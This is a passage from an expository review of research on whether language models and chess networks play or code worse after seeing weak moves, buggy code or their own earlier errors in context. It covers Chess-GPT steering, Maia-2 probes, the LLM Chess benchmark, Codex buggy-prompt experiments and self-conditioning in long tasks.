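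Another possibility is that the vector concentrated the model's probabilities on the most likely moves. In a program that samples its moves, this would make the choices less random, which could improve play. Badanin cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which imitation models beat the players they had learned from once the program chose less randomly among the predicted moves.

Karvonen did not compare his vector with a random one of the same size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses such random vectors, and vectors computed from shuffled labels, to check that an effect depends on the particular direction. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested random vectors on Maia-2, a chess model that takes the players' ratings as input. At the lowest ratings, adding a random vector raised the share of best moves only from 14.4% to 16.3%, while adding vectors linked to chess concepts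 raised it to 42.7%. A random vector would probably have done little for Chess-GPT too, but that result would not rule out the possibility that Karvonen's vector helps by making the game look more normal.

The effect of subtracting the vector is easier to interpret. The larger model's win rate in normal games fell from 69.6% to 11.9%, while more than 98% of its moves remained legal. The model seems to play weaker chess while still tracking where the pieces are, so the direction can control the level of play. Together with the recovery, this makes it most likely that random opening moves cause a substantial part of the loss through the same direction, but the results don't prove it.

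Two more experiments would strengthen the case. Running the board probes on games with random openings, before and after steering, would show whether the vector repairs the network's internal representation of the board. Karvonen could also have randomized only one side's opening moves. In his games, as in Carlini's, both sides had played absurdly, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when only its opponent has blundered.

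## Maia-2: what a model still knows when it plays like a beginner

Chess-GPT has to work out both the board and the players' level from a list of moves, so a strange opening can harm its play in two ways at once. Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, takes the current board and a rating for each player as input, without any earlier moves. If a researcher gives Maia-2 the same position with a rating of 1000 and then 2000, any change in its move must come from the rating. Jiao and colleagues used Maia-2 to study what happens to a model's chess knowledge when it plays like a beginner. The low rating barely changed what they could read from the network about the board, and they recovered most of the stronger moves by retraining only the last layer.

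### One network for every level

The original Maia was a set of separate networks, one for each level of play, so comparing two levels also meant comparing two sets of weights. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network, whose predictions change more smoothly with the rating. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Maia-2 predicts the move a human played about 53% of the time, compared with at most 45% for engines that play to win. At a low rating, it should blunder where beginners do.

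The rating enters the network partway through. A convolutional network first turns the board into eight tokens, which then pass through two transformer blocks. In each block, every token has a query, a list of numbers that determines how much information it takes from each of the other tokens. Maia-2 adds a term for the ratings to the queries:

Q' = Q + (a, o)M

Here a and o are learned vectors for the ratings of the player to move and the opponent, (a, o) joins them end to end, and M is a learned matrix. The rating thus changes how the blocks combine the features of the board, but not the features they start with. After the second block, the network condenses the tokens into 1,024 numbers, written z below. The output layer turns these into a score for each move:

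scores = Wz + b

W and b are the same for every rating, so when Maia-2 changes its move, the cause must be a change in z.

The two ratings can differ, and Tang and colleagues gave games between unequal players extra weight in training. Jiao and colleagues always set the two ratings equal, so their results don't show how Maia-2 plays when only its opponent is weak.

### The same facts at every rating

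Jiao and colleagues considered two explanations for weak play at a low rating. The network might represent less of what matters in the position, such as no longer representing an attack on its queen. Or it might still represent the attack but give it less influence over the choice of move. They call this the difference between encoding knowledge and externalizing it.

The researchers needed positions in which the rating clearly changed the quality of the move. They ran Maia-2 at 11 rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, on positions from Lichess games. They kept a position if the model chose a worse move at low levels, switched to the engine's best move at some higher level and never switched back. The move at the lowest level also had to be a blunder, meaning that it lowered the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1.15 million positions.

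They then wrote exact tests for 172 chess concepts. Of these, 128 concern a single square, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others cover the safety of the king and queen, forks, pins and structural features such as a pair of bishops. In 93.6% of the positions, at least one of these concepts required a response that the high-level moves provided and the low-level moves did not. If a low rating removed the knowledge behind the better moves, probes for these concepts should become less accurate.

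For each concept and skill level, Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy varied little with skill level. Its standard deviation across the 11 levels, averaged over the concepts, was 0.57 percentage points.

Probes trained separately for each skill level could miss a change in how the model stores the same facts. Jiao and colleagues therefore tested each probe on the other levels without retraining it. Average accuracy fell only to about 95.5%. Probes trained at the highest level were about 93% accurate on the lowest, an error rate of 7% instead of 4%. The rating therefore changes the representation only slightly.

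Some of this stability probably comes from Maia-2's design. The convolutional network processes the board before the rating has any effect, and the transformer blocks add to its output instead of replacing it. In a language model, by contrast, a description of a novice at the start of the prompt can affect how every layer processes the question that follows. Stable encoding in Maia-2 is therefore weak evidence that a language model's encoding would be equally stable.

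The 172 concepts also describe only the current board. None covers planning several moves ahead, which Jiao and colleagues leave for future work. Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 and found that its overall evaluation of the board did vary with the rating, while concepts that don't depend on skill stayed the same. At a low rating, the network may represent that its queen is under attack and still evaluate the exchange that follows incorrectly.

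### Better moves from the beginner's state

Jiao and colleagues tested whether the state at low skill levels could support better moves. They froze the whole network except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters, and retrained that layer to pick the best move from z at every skill level. Like a linear probe, this layer is too simple to calculate tactics itself.

The researchers trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, and tested each layer on positions not used in training. They also tried amplifying internal features without retraining anything, as explained below. The table gives the percentage of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move.

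| Rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The steep rise in the unchanged column is partly due to how the positions were chosen. Maia-2 fails all of them at the lowest level and solves all of them at the highest, which the table omits. The gap between levels would be smaller in ordinary positions. The study also does not cover positions that Maia-2 fails to solve at any rating.

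Retraining the output layer nearly removed the gap between skill levels. At the levels where Maia-2 had missed the best move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%.

Jiao and colleagues tested whether the new layers had simply learned to play better chess in general, in which case a layer trained for one concept should also help with the others. Much of the gain disappeared when they applied layers to concepts they weren't trained for, and at ratings of 1200 and above these layers did worse on average than the original one.

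The new layers' training data had also included low-level states, so they might have learned corrections specific to those states. To rule this out, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers only on states from the highest level. These still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band. Most of the information a layer uses to find the better move must therefore be present at both levels in much the same form. The original layer's scores differ between the two levels by W(z_high − z_low), and the new weights evidently make that difference matter much less.

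For the other intervention, Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 16,384 features. For each concept, they found the features that best separated positions with the concept from those without it. They multiplied the activity of up to 20 of these features by a factor between 2 and 20 and put the result back into the second block. They left all of Maia-2's weights unchanged, including those in the output layer.

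In the lowest band, amplifying these features helped far more than amplifying random ones, so the gain did not come from just any disturbance to the network. Probes trained before the intervention were on average only 0.86 percentage points more accurate after it, so the intervention is unlikely to have worked by supplying facts the network had lacked.

### A hint in the test

The 82.8% probably overstates what the low-level state can supply unaided, because Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each layer only on positions in which the best move deals with that layer's concept. For example, if the concept is an insufficiently defended enemy piece on e4 and the usual response is to capture it, a layer that favours every move to e4 will often be right, whatever else z contains.

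Testing the layers on other concepts doesn't rule out this shortcut, because a layer that favours moves to e4 would do badly there too, on positions where the important moves are to other squares. A layer trained only on high-level states could learn the same shortcut. Retraining only b, which shifts each move's score by a fixed amount regardless of z, would show how much of the gain comes from the shortcut.

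Amplifying features is less open to this objection, because Jiao and colleagues chose the features by whether a concept was present, not by which move was best. However, they tuned how many features to amplify, and how strongly, to produce more best moves. In both experiments they also selected the concept that mattered in each position, which a player has to notice unaided. A beginner who is told "look at your rook" often finds the right move too, but we would not conclude that the beginner plays like an expert.

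The evidence still suggests that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses what it represents. The probe results are evidence that the model doesn't lose simple facts about the board, and amplifying those facts improves its moves. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that this is the only way the rating affects play.

Their study also doesn't test how a model infers a level, P(z | context), because Maia-2 is told the level directly. Here z is the type of author, as in the formula from the first section, not the 1,024 numbers above. The experiments cover only how the next move depends on a known level, P(next | context, z).

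### What the rating changes inside Maia-3

A related experiment by Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, shows where in a network the rating has its effect. It uses Maia-3, a newer model with eight layers of 16 attention heads. Each head is a separate unit that moves information between squares. For a rating k, the network combines the board with the vector

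e(k) = e_weak + (k/5000)(e_strong − e_weak)

where e_weak and e_strong are learned. Raising the rating therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, much as Karvonen's steering did in Chess-GPT, except that Maia-3 learned to use this vector in training.

Litman removed each head's output in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads whose removal changed the score more. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper into the network for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for the same forks by other pieces. It moved deeper with every 100-point increase in rating.

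The average also moved deeper for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so the shift does not simply reflect growing confidence in good moves. It also does not seem to measure how far ahead the network calculates, since it was no larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one.

With the weights fixed, a higher rating makes deeper heads contribute more to the computation. This fits the idea that Maia-2 uses the same knowledge differently at different levels. But the deeper heads might also compute something that the network does not represent at all at a low rating. Litman's results leave this open because they measure each head's effect on the move, not what the network encodes. Running the concept probes on Maia-3 would test more strictly than on Maia-2 whether the encoding stays the same across ratings, because Maia-3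 combines the rating with the board before the transformer layers begin.

### A rating given in words

Jiao and colleagues say their experiments do not show that large language models use the same mechanism, or that weak answers are a sign of deliberate concealment. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide a partial link to language models in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*. They connected Qwen3, an open language model, to the chess engine Lc0. A small network converts the engine's internal activations into 32 tokens and inserts them into the language model's context. The combined system, LLAMIA, receives the player's rating as part of a written instruction.

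The engine doesn't receive the rating, so the 32 tokens for a given board are the same whatever the prompt says. Harini and colleagues found that the rating in the prompt changed the language model's attention to these tokens in a position with a back-rank mate, where a rook or queen checkmates a king trapped behind its own pawns. With a rating of 2000, attention was concentrated on the pieces and squares involved in the mate, while with a rating of 1100 it was spread over the material on the board.

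This is a single position, and attention alone does not show what determined the move. To find that out, a researcher would have to alter the tokens that received more attention at 2000 and check whether the model then missed the mate.

LLAMIA's accuracy at predicting human moves does not show whether it adapts to the rating either. The largest version correctly predicted 51% to 55% of moves by players at five ratings from 1100 to 1900. But in Tang and colleagues' tests, one of the original Maia networks, trained only on players rated about 1500, correctly predicted 51% to 53% of moves for three groups ranging from weaker to stronger players. A model can therefore score about equally well across ratings without using the rating. It would be more informative to give LLAMIA the wrong rating for each player and measure how much its accuracy drops.

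The LLAMIA paper is inconsistent about whether the model was trained on human moves. The main text says it was not, but the appendix describes 500,000 positions from Lichess, grouped by rating and paired with the moves people played. If the appendix is right, Harini and colleagues trained LLAMIA to imitate players at a stated level, as Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2. An ordinary language model, without such training, might respond quite differently to the same prompt.

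## A chess benchmark with a random opponent: the dispute over low scores

Unlike the Maia networks, general-purpose chat models haven't been trained to play at a stated rating. Many of them can't beat an opponent that picks its moves at random in LLM Chess, a benchmark that the independent researcher Maxim Saplin began in 2024. Early in 2025 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggested that the random opponent might be causing the low scores, because a model that sees absurd moves may infer that its own moves should be absurd too. LLM Chess is a poor test of this idea because it doesn't show the models any earlier moves. When its developers showed two models the earlier moves, both blundered less.

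### Thirty games against random moves

The idea for the benchmark came from a course exercise in which two AI agents played each other at chess. Saplin recalls in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that neither agent could deliver checkmate, even when he told one of them that it was a beginner. He therefore replaced one agent with a program that plays random legal moves. None of the first 13 models he tested won a game against it.

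Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, extended the test to more than 50 models. Each model plays 30 games as Black. For every move, the program opens a new conversation, tells the model that it is a professional chess player and offers it three actions: see the board, see a list of the legal moves, or make a move. A model loses the game if it gives no valid answer in three attempts, or if it uses up ten turns of conversation without moving. After 100 moves by each side the game counts as a draw. The score is

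½ + ½ × (wins − losses) / games

so a model that draws every game gets 50%. Only reasoning models did better than that. The table shows how the games ended, in percent, averaged over the 15 reasoning models and 29 other models that scored above zero.

| Result for the model | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Win by checkmate | 45.4 | 0.7 |
| Draw | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Loss by checkmate | 0.0 | 2.8 |
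| Loss through instruction errors | 24.4 | 71.9 |

Another 35 models scored zero because they broke the rules of the conversation in every game.

Instruction errors account for most, but not all, of the failures. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o made no such errors in its 30 games. It drew 90% of them, nearly always by reaching the move limit, and the random mover checkmated it twice as often as the reverse. Saplin also noticed that the few non-reasoning models that occasionally won tended to have less material than the random mover.

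The strongest models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Its lowest level corresponds to about 250 Elo on chess.com, and each further level adds about 125. OpenAI's o3, set to low reasoning effort, scored highest, at about 758. On the same scale, the average chess.com player is rated 611 and the random mover −122.

### The exchange about the implied player

The argument took place on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. A commenter cited an early version of the leaderboard, on which most games were draws and the best model, o1-preview, won 47%. Gwern doubted that these results reflected the models' ability, given OpenAI's own chess results and the large collection of games in its training data. Gwern suspected that random moves bias the test because they disrupt the persona that a model would otherwise take from the game.

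Another commenter found this plausible only in hindsight. Programmers often use a random player as the baseline that a real chess program has to beat, so the commenter expected the training data to contain many games in which a random mover loses badly. The commenter also pointed out that the prompt asks for strong play. Gwern replied that records of random chess are rare and mentioned OpenAI's filter against players rated below 1800. The commenter quickly found one game on Reddit in which a person crushed a random program, but after a few more minutes without finding another, conceded that Gwern might be right that such games are rare.

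As the two-player example in the first section showed, an opponent's blunders lower the estimate of one's own side's strength only if weak players tend to meet other weak players. The disagreement therefore depends on how often one side plays well in training games where the other seems to move at random, and neither commenter had real figures for this. In the example, the model's side had a 0.75 probability of being strong before any moves. Recognizing a random mover should raise that estimate to 0.9 if nine in ten opponents of random movers play well, but lower it to 0.1 if only one in ten does.

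If OpenAI's filter applied to these models, it weakens both positions. It removes most games between two beginners, which Gwern's suspicion depends on, and any games with random programs, which the reply depends on. A model with almost no random chess in its training data would have to treat such a game as the most similar kind it was trained on. The obvious candidates are beginners' games and joke games, in which the two sides usually play alike. That favours Gwern's position, at least for the first few moves.

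But if the model's own moves are sound, the record soon looks like a competent player beating a very weak one, whatever level of play the model expected at first. Acher's trial fits this, since GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received the full record and still beat a random mover in nearly every game it finished. A model that starts badly would see its own bad moves in the record, and might go on playing badly.

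### What the models could see

All of this assumes that the model sees the earlier moves, and in LLM Chess it doesn't. Kolasani and colleagues start every move from a blank conversation, so the model sees only the current board and, if it asks, the legal moves. They chose this during the benchmark's first trials, partly because including the history made the prompt longer and led some models to break the rules of the conversation more often. The prompt that Saplin published with his 2024 results contains no earlier moves either, so models in the version discussed on LessWrong could not have seen a run of silly moves.

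An odd position can still hint at how well each player plays. In a sample game from the paper's appendix, White moves the king out by the third move, while Black brings out pieces and soon castles. Anyone looking at that board could guess that White is hopeless and Black is not. This hint is much weaker than a list of moves, though, and in this game it favors Black, the model's side.

The published scores allow a rough check on whether such positions lower a model's play. At its medium setting, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 53.8% against Dragon's lowest level, which places the model about 400 Elo points above the random mover. By the Elo formula, it should score about 91% against random moves. It scored 84.3% over 159 games, losing none but drawing some by stalemate, by having too few pieces left to give checkmate, or by reaching the move limit. Stalemating a beaten opponent is a typical beginner's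 error, so level inference could have played a part. But a large effect is unlikely, because the shortfall is only about seven percentage points.

At its low setting, o3 scored 82% against Dragon's lowest level and 72% against the fifth. Its rating of 758, less 35 points for playing Black, predicts about 94% and 46%. The gap could suggest, as Gwern's view would have it, that o3 played down to the weaker opponent. The likelier explanation is that Dragon's lowest levels differ by less than their nominal 125 points. Grok 3 Mini's scores also fell more slowly than the formula predicts, and o3 scored 96% against the random mover, the weakest opponent of all, which is evidence against playing down.

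### Adding the earlier moves

Kolasani and colleagues also changed one part of the test at a time for two reasoning models, both at their low settings. The table shows the scores against the random mover, in percent. FEN, a one-line code for a chess position, replaces the benchmark's usual drawing of the board in chess symbols.

| What the model receives | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 61.7 | 73.3 |
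| Standard test plus earlier moves | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board, legal moves and earlier moves in the prompt | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| FEN code in place of the drawing | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN code, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini both scored higher in the standard test when they were given the move history. More tellingly, the share of their moves that were blunders fell from 9.1% to 3.5% for Grok 3 Mini and from 11.2% to 1.6% for o4-mini. If the random moves in the history had made the models imitate a weak player, they should have played worse. The paper concludes that earlier moves, if anything, help the models avoid blunders.

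The changes in score are small for 30 games. Grok 3 Mini's gain is equivalent to turning four losses into wins, and o4-mini's to turning one. Where the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, adding the history lowered one model's score by the equivalent of one and a half games and the other's by half a game, which could easily be chance. The blunder rates are less noisy because they average over every move, but they can miss serious mistakes by a player who is far ahead. The paper counts a move as a blunder when it lowers the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, and a player who is two queens ahead and loses one drops only from 99.9% to about 96%. If the history helped the models get ahead sooner, some of their later mistakes would no longer have counted as blunders.

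Showing the history may lower the skill level that the model infers, but it may also help the model understand the position or keep to a plan. The experiment measures only the combined effect, so a larger benefit could mask a small penalty from random moves. Both models had also learned to reason before answering, and the prompt told them that they were professionals. A base model that continues a game record has neither of these protections against a penalty. For the two models tested, however, the result makes a large penalty unlikely.

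### Rules, boards and prompts

The form of the test explains a good part of the low scores, even if the opponent's moves don't. Kolasani and colleagues found that 54 of the 76 models in a larger sample had some games that ended abnormally. Per 1,000 moves, the models gave about 123 answers that the program could not read as an action and about 75 illegal moves. The typical failure was a wordy reply where the program expected a short command.

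In a further test, a second model wrote the final answer. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 32.3% against the random mover. When a GPT-4.1 model combined DeepSeek-R1's suggestions with those of two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, the score was 62.9% and every game ran to its natural end. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. GPT-4.1 mini won no games when it filled both roles, so the good moves must have come mostly from the reasoning models. These models could already play well enough to beat a random mover much more often than they did alone, but the required answer format held them back.

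Replacing the drawing of the board with the FEN code had about as large an effect on o4-mini, raising its score from 73.3% to 95.0% against the same opponent, still with no history. Grok 3 Mini's score barely changed. Some of o4-mini's gain may come from extra information, because the FEN code also records which side may still castle and the drawing does not.

The rival explanation for Carlini's result was that the model lost track of the board. Here the models can look at the position before every move, so they don't have to reconstruct it from a record, but they can still misread it or fail to work out what the rules allow. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%. A commenter in the LessWrong exchange had suggested that such a list might hurt performance, citing Dynomight's finding that it made models play worse, but that does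 not seem to hold for these two.

*ChessBench* (2026), another chess test for language models, shows a similar dependence, according to a summary of its results that the Claude chatbot wrote in July 2026. A Claude Opus model chose a legal move 73% of the time when given the list of legal moves, and 8% of the time without it. The summary presents this as proof that the models have no adequate picture of the board. But it adds that they may only have trouble working out which moves are legal, and that the 27% of moves that were illegal even with the list may have some other cause.

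None of these causes accounts for GPT-4o, which followed the instructions and had the legal moves available but still moved its pieces back and forth until the move limit. More reasoning effort raised the scores of several reasoning models by up to 20 points, so part of the difficulty is probably calculating a way to win. Dynomight improved GPT-4o's play with examples and a repeated move list, which suggests that the format also held it back. If so, its low score is a poor measure of its capability, though it fairly reflects how the model performs under this prompt.

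### Scores in 2026

The models in the paper are now old. In September 2025 Saplin added a note that the newest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average chess.com player. According to a June 2026 copy of the live *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the better reasoning models of 2025 mastered both the instructions and the game. The leaderboard now combines games against the random mover and against Dragon into a single rating. If random moves lowered a model's level of play, this rating would average two different levels. The leaderboard measures the random mover's strength precisely, but that would not correct the problem.

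*ChessArena* (2026) found weaker play in more than 800 games by 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, the original Maia network for players rated about 1100, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess, and it played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models.

Ratings from different tests can't be compared directly. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led one chess leaderboard in April with 1869 points. In July the same model led *ChessBench* with 1149. On a common scale, a gap of 720 points would give the higher-rated player an expected score of 98%. Each test has its own pool of opponents, prompt and rules about illegal moves, and we can't tell from the two ratings alone how much each of these contributes to the gap.

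Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) also uses odd positions without their move history. It contains 100 positions, each with a single best move. Each comes from a game in which both sides made six random moves before the engine Stockfish took over at a randomly chosen strength. Models receive only the FEN code. When the test came out in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five human players, most of them rated between 1700 and 2400, solved between 40% and 75% of a somewhat harder sample of 20. Because the positions are hard for good players too, a low score is not evidence that a model has taken the random opening as a cue to play badly. A second set of equal difficulty, generated without the random moves, would show whether the opening matters.

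### The missing half of the experiment

LLM Chess ran its history ablation only on games against a random opponent, so it can't separate the general benefit of seeing earlier moves from a penalty for seeing bad ones. To separate them, researchers would also need games against a strong opponent. A fixed-strength engine could play the model's side against a random mover in one set of games and a strong player in another. Researchers would stop the games at positions with one clear best move and match positions across the two sets for material, evaluation and difficulty. Most of the matched positions would come from early in the game, because a random mover soon reaches a losing position. The model would then choose a move in each position, once with the earlier moves shown and once without.

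If Q is the share of best moves in each of the four conditions, the quantity of interest is

D = (Q_random, shown − Q_random, hidden) − (Q_strong, shown − Q_strong, hidden)

The first bracket is what the history adds after random play, and the second is what it adds after strong play. Any general benefit of seeing the moves cancels out, as does any leftover difference in difficulty between the two sets that affects the shown and hidden conditions equally. If D is clearly negative, bad moves by the opponent alone lower the quality of the model's play, as Gwern suspected. If the penalty comes only from odd positions, it will appear in the hidden conditions but not in D.

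The prompt should show the board in all four conditions, so that the model never has to reconstruct the position from strange moves, and the scoring should count illegal moves separately from poor ones. To detect a D of five percentage points reliably, a researcher would need about 3,000 positions per condition if all the answers were independent, and fewer if the same positions were used with and without the history. Each position takes a single move instead of a whole game, so the test needs less compute than that number suggests. The test should also include a model that only continues a PGN record, with no instruction to play like a professional, because an effect of the opponent's moves is most likely to appear there.

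## Mistakes already in the context: buggy code and long tasks

In LLM Chess, the opponent made the bad moves. When a model finishes a half-written program or works through a long task, the mistakes are in the text it is continuing, so they are direct evidence about the author whose work it continues. Several studies have found that models do worse after such mistakes. The model may be inferring that the author is less skilled, but there are other possible reasons.

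Suppose a bookkeeper writes down a wrong subtotal and a colleague takes over the page. The colleague might respond in one of three ways, and only the first involves inferring a level of skill. The colleague might decide that the ledger is careless work and continue carelessly, in which case new mistakes of various kinds should appear, including in sums that don't depend on the subtotal. The colleague might instead copy what is on the page, in which case the same mistake should recur, but the colleague would copy correct entries just as readily. Or the colleague might trust the subtotal and add to it correctly, so that every later total is wrong by the same amount until someone corrects the subtotal.

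### Buggy solutions to other problems

The earliest of these experiments is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a set of OpenAI's GPT models further trained on public code from GitHub. The experiment used HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, each with a written description of a function and tests that a correct solution must pass.

OpenAI's researchers wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems. One function should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the first planet is farther from the sun than the second. Another should sort the letters within each word, but a single wrong letter in the code makes it sort the whole sentence instead. The researchers then had Codex solve 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples from other problems. Either all three examples were correct or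 all three had subtle bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. In some prompts, the researchers added a comment in which they told the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. This helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones.

The formula from the first section predicts this pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of authors are careful and get 90% of such problems right, while the rest get 50% right. With no examples, the expected success rate is 82%. Three correct examples raise the probability of a careful author to 0.96 and the success rate to 88%. Three buggy examples lower the probability to 0.03 and the success rate to 51%. But correct examples can also help in other ways, such as by showing the expected format, so their advantage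 over an empty prompt may not come from the model inferring a higher skill level.

The researchers thought it unlikely that much of the effect came from the buggy prompts confusing the model by being unlike its training data, a possibility Carlini also raised about absurd chess moves. GitHub contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common bugs, which often let a program run without an error message but give the wrong answer. The gap's growth with model size also fits level inference, since a larger model should be better at judging what kind of author it is reading. But the gap could instead grow because a larger model has more skill to lose.

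The design is useful because the problem Codex had to solve was intact. Its solution didn't depend on the earlier functions, so Codex had no wrong premise to trust, and it couldn't directly copy a bug from a function about planets into a function about vowels. It could still have copied the type of bug, for example by following one off-by-one error with another. Comparing the bugs in the prompt with those in the output would show how often this happened.

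Codex may instead have treated the three examples as a collection of faulty programs that a competent author had compiled on purpose. Every example in the buggy condition was wrong, whereas a careless programmer would usually get some right. Prompts with one or two buggy examples out of three would look more like the work of a fallible programmer.

Among other remedies, the paper proposes that developers label the training code by quality and then put the "high quality" label in the prompt when people use the model. This uses the same mechanism that may have caused the problem, in which the model infers from the prompt which authors to imitate. With the label, it would rely less on the surrounding code to do so.

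### A bug in the unfinished program

Programmers who use code completion are more likely to have a bug in the function they are writing than in three unrelated functions above it. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues studied this situation in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023). They replaced an operator in correct HumanEval solutions with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They kept an altered program only if it failed at least one test, then cut it off somewhere after the change and gave the first part to a model to complete. This produced 1,896 test cases. They built a second set from coding contest submissions, pairing a rejected program with the same person's later, accepted one.

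The table shows the percentage of completed programs that passed all the tests. It covers the 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen and the 6-billion-parameter version of InCoder, both open code models of the time.

| What the model receives | CodeGen, changed operator | InCoder, changed operator | CodeGen, contest bugs | InCoder, contest bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9 | 50.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 |
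| First part with a bug | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| No first part | 9.3 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

The drop from 54.9% to 3.1% is poor evidence that the models inferred a lower skill level from the buggy code. Dinh and colleagues define a potential bug as a change that makes the reference completion fail, so a model that wrote exactly the lines that belong after the correct version would fail every time, however skilled those lines were. The low score mostly shows that the models treated the code they were given as correct or failed to work around the bug.

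A model can often work around the bug. In one problem, the program must check whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the bug subtracts each transaction instead of adding it. The running balance then has the wrong sign, so the program would still be correct if the next line checked for a balance above zero. CodeGen changed its completion in response to the bug, but the new program was also wrong.

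The last row of the table is harder to dismiss, because the models did better when they wrote the whole function themselves. Dinh and colleagues point out that a well-behaved model should treat the user's draft as a hint and at worst discard it. These models only continued text, however. Most programs in their training data that begin with a line go on to use it, so a text predictor tends to keep what is already there.

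Dinh and colleagues also tried to repair the code before the model continued it. To find the line most likely to contain the bug, they measured how much less probable each token was than a language model's first choice, and picked the line with the largest gap. After InCoder rewrote that line, CodeGen's success rate rose from 3.1% to 24.9% on the changed operators. On the contest bugs it rose only from 4.3% to 7.2%, a smaller gain than CodeGen got from deleting the first part altogether. A model's probabilities can thus contain evidence that a line is wrong even when its completions don't reflect it. Similarly, Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 at a low rating still represented threats that it did not act on.

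*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gave a similar task to CodeGen and six other models, including GPT-4o, using places in real code where programmers had once made a mistake. On average, the models produced 149 buggy completions and 151 correct ones. GPT-4's accuracy was 12.27% on this code, compared with 29.85% on ordinary code. Places where people make mistakes are presumably harder, so the lower accuracy alone is weak evidence about the cause.

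The models' bugs were identical to the historical ones in 44.44% of cases. A model that had merely become careless would make many different mistakes, and seldom the exact one a particular programmer had made. The models may have seen the old buggy code in training, or learned which mistake people usually make at such a point. Either way, they reproduced a specific error, as a good predictor of human code would, and the context didn't need to contain any sign of a weak programmer.

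### A running total over a hundred turns

In all these experiments, the mistakes came from people. A model that works on a task for many steps also adds its own output to the context, including its errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether those errors cause more errors.

The task is meant to need no knowledge or planning, so that success depends only on careful execution. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the user gives one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with only the new total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time.

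If accuracy stayed at p on every turn, the probability of getting through t turns without a mistake would be p to the power t. At 99% accuracy, this probability would fall below one half after 69 turns. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this first test, it fell below one half within 15 turns, so the model's average accuracy over those turns can't have been much above 95%. Accuracy per turn did fall as the conversation went on.

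Length alone could cause a decline like this, since language models often do worse with a long context whatever it contains. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They controlled what share of these were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contains no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of errors rises, length can't explain the further drop.

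Sinha and colleagues found that models can lose accuracy both because a task is long and because the history contains mistakes. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the researchers added errors. The largest models tested in this way, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they also became less accurate as the share of errors increased. Using a larger model therefore largely removes the effect of length, at least over 100 turns, but not the effect of the model's own mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

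Even a moderate effect of this kind can build up over a long task. Suppose the error rate on each turn is a + bf, where a is the base rate and f is the share of earlier answers that were wrong. In the long run, f settles at a / (1 − b). If a is 2%, the model eventually makes errors on 4% of turns when b = 0.5, and on 10% when b = 0.8. These figures are invented, and the real relationship may not be linear.

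Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Trusting a wrong total therefore can't explain the result.

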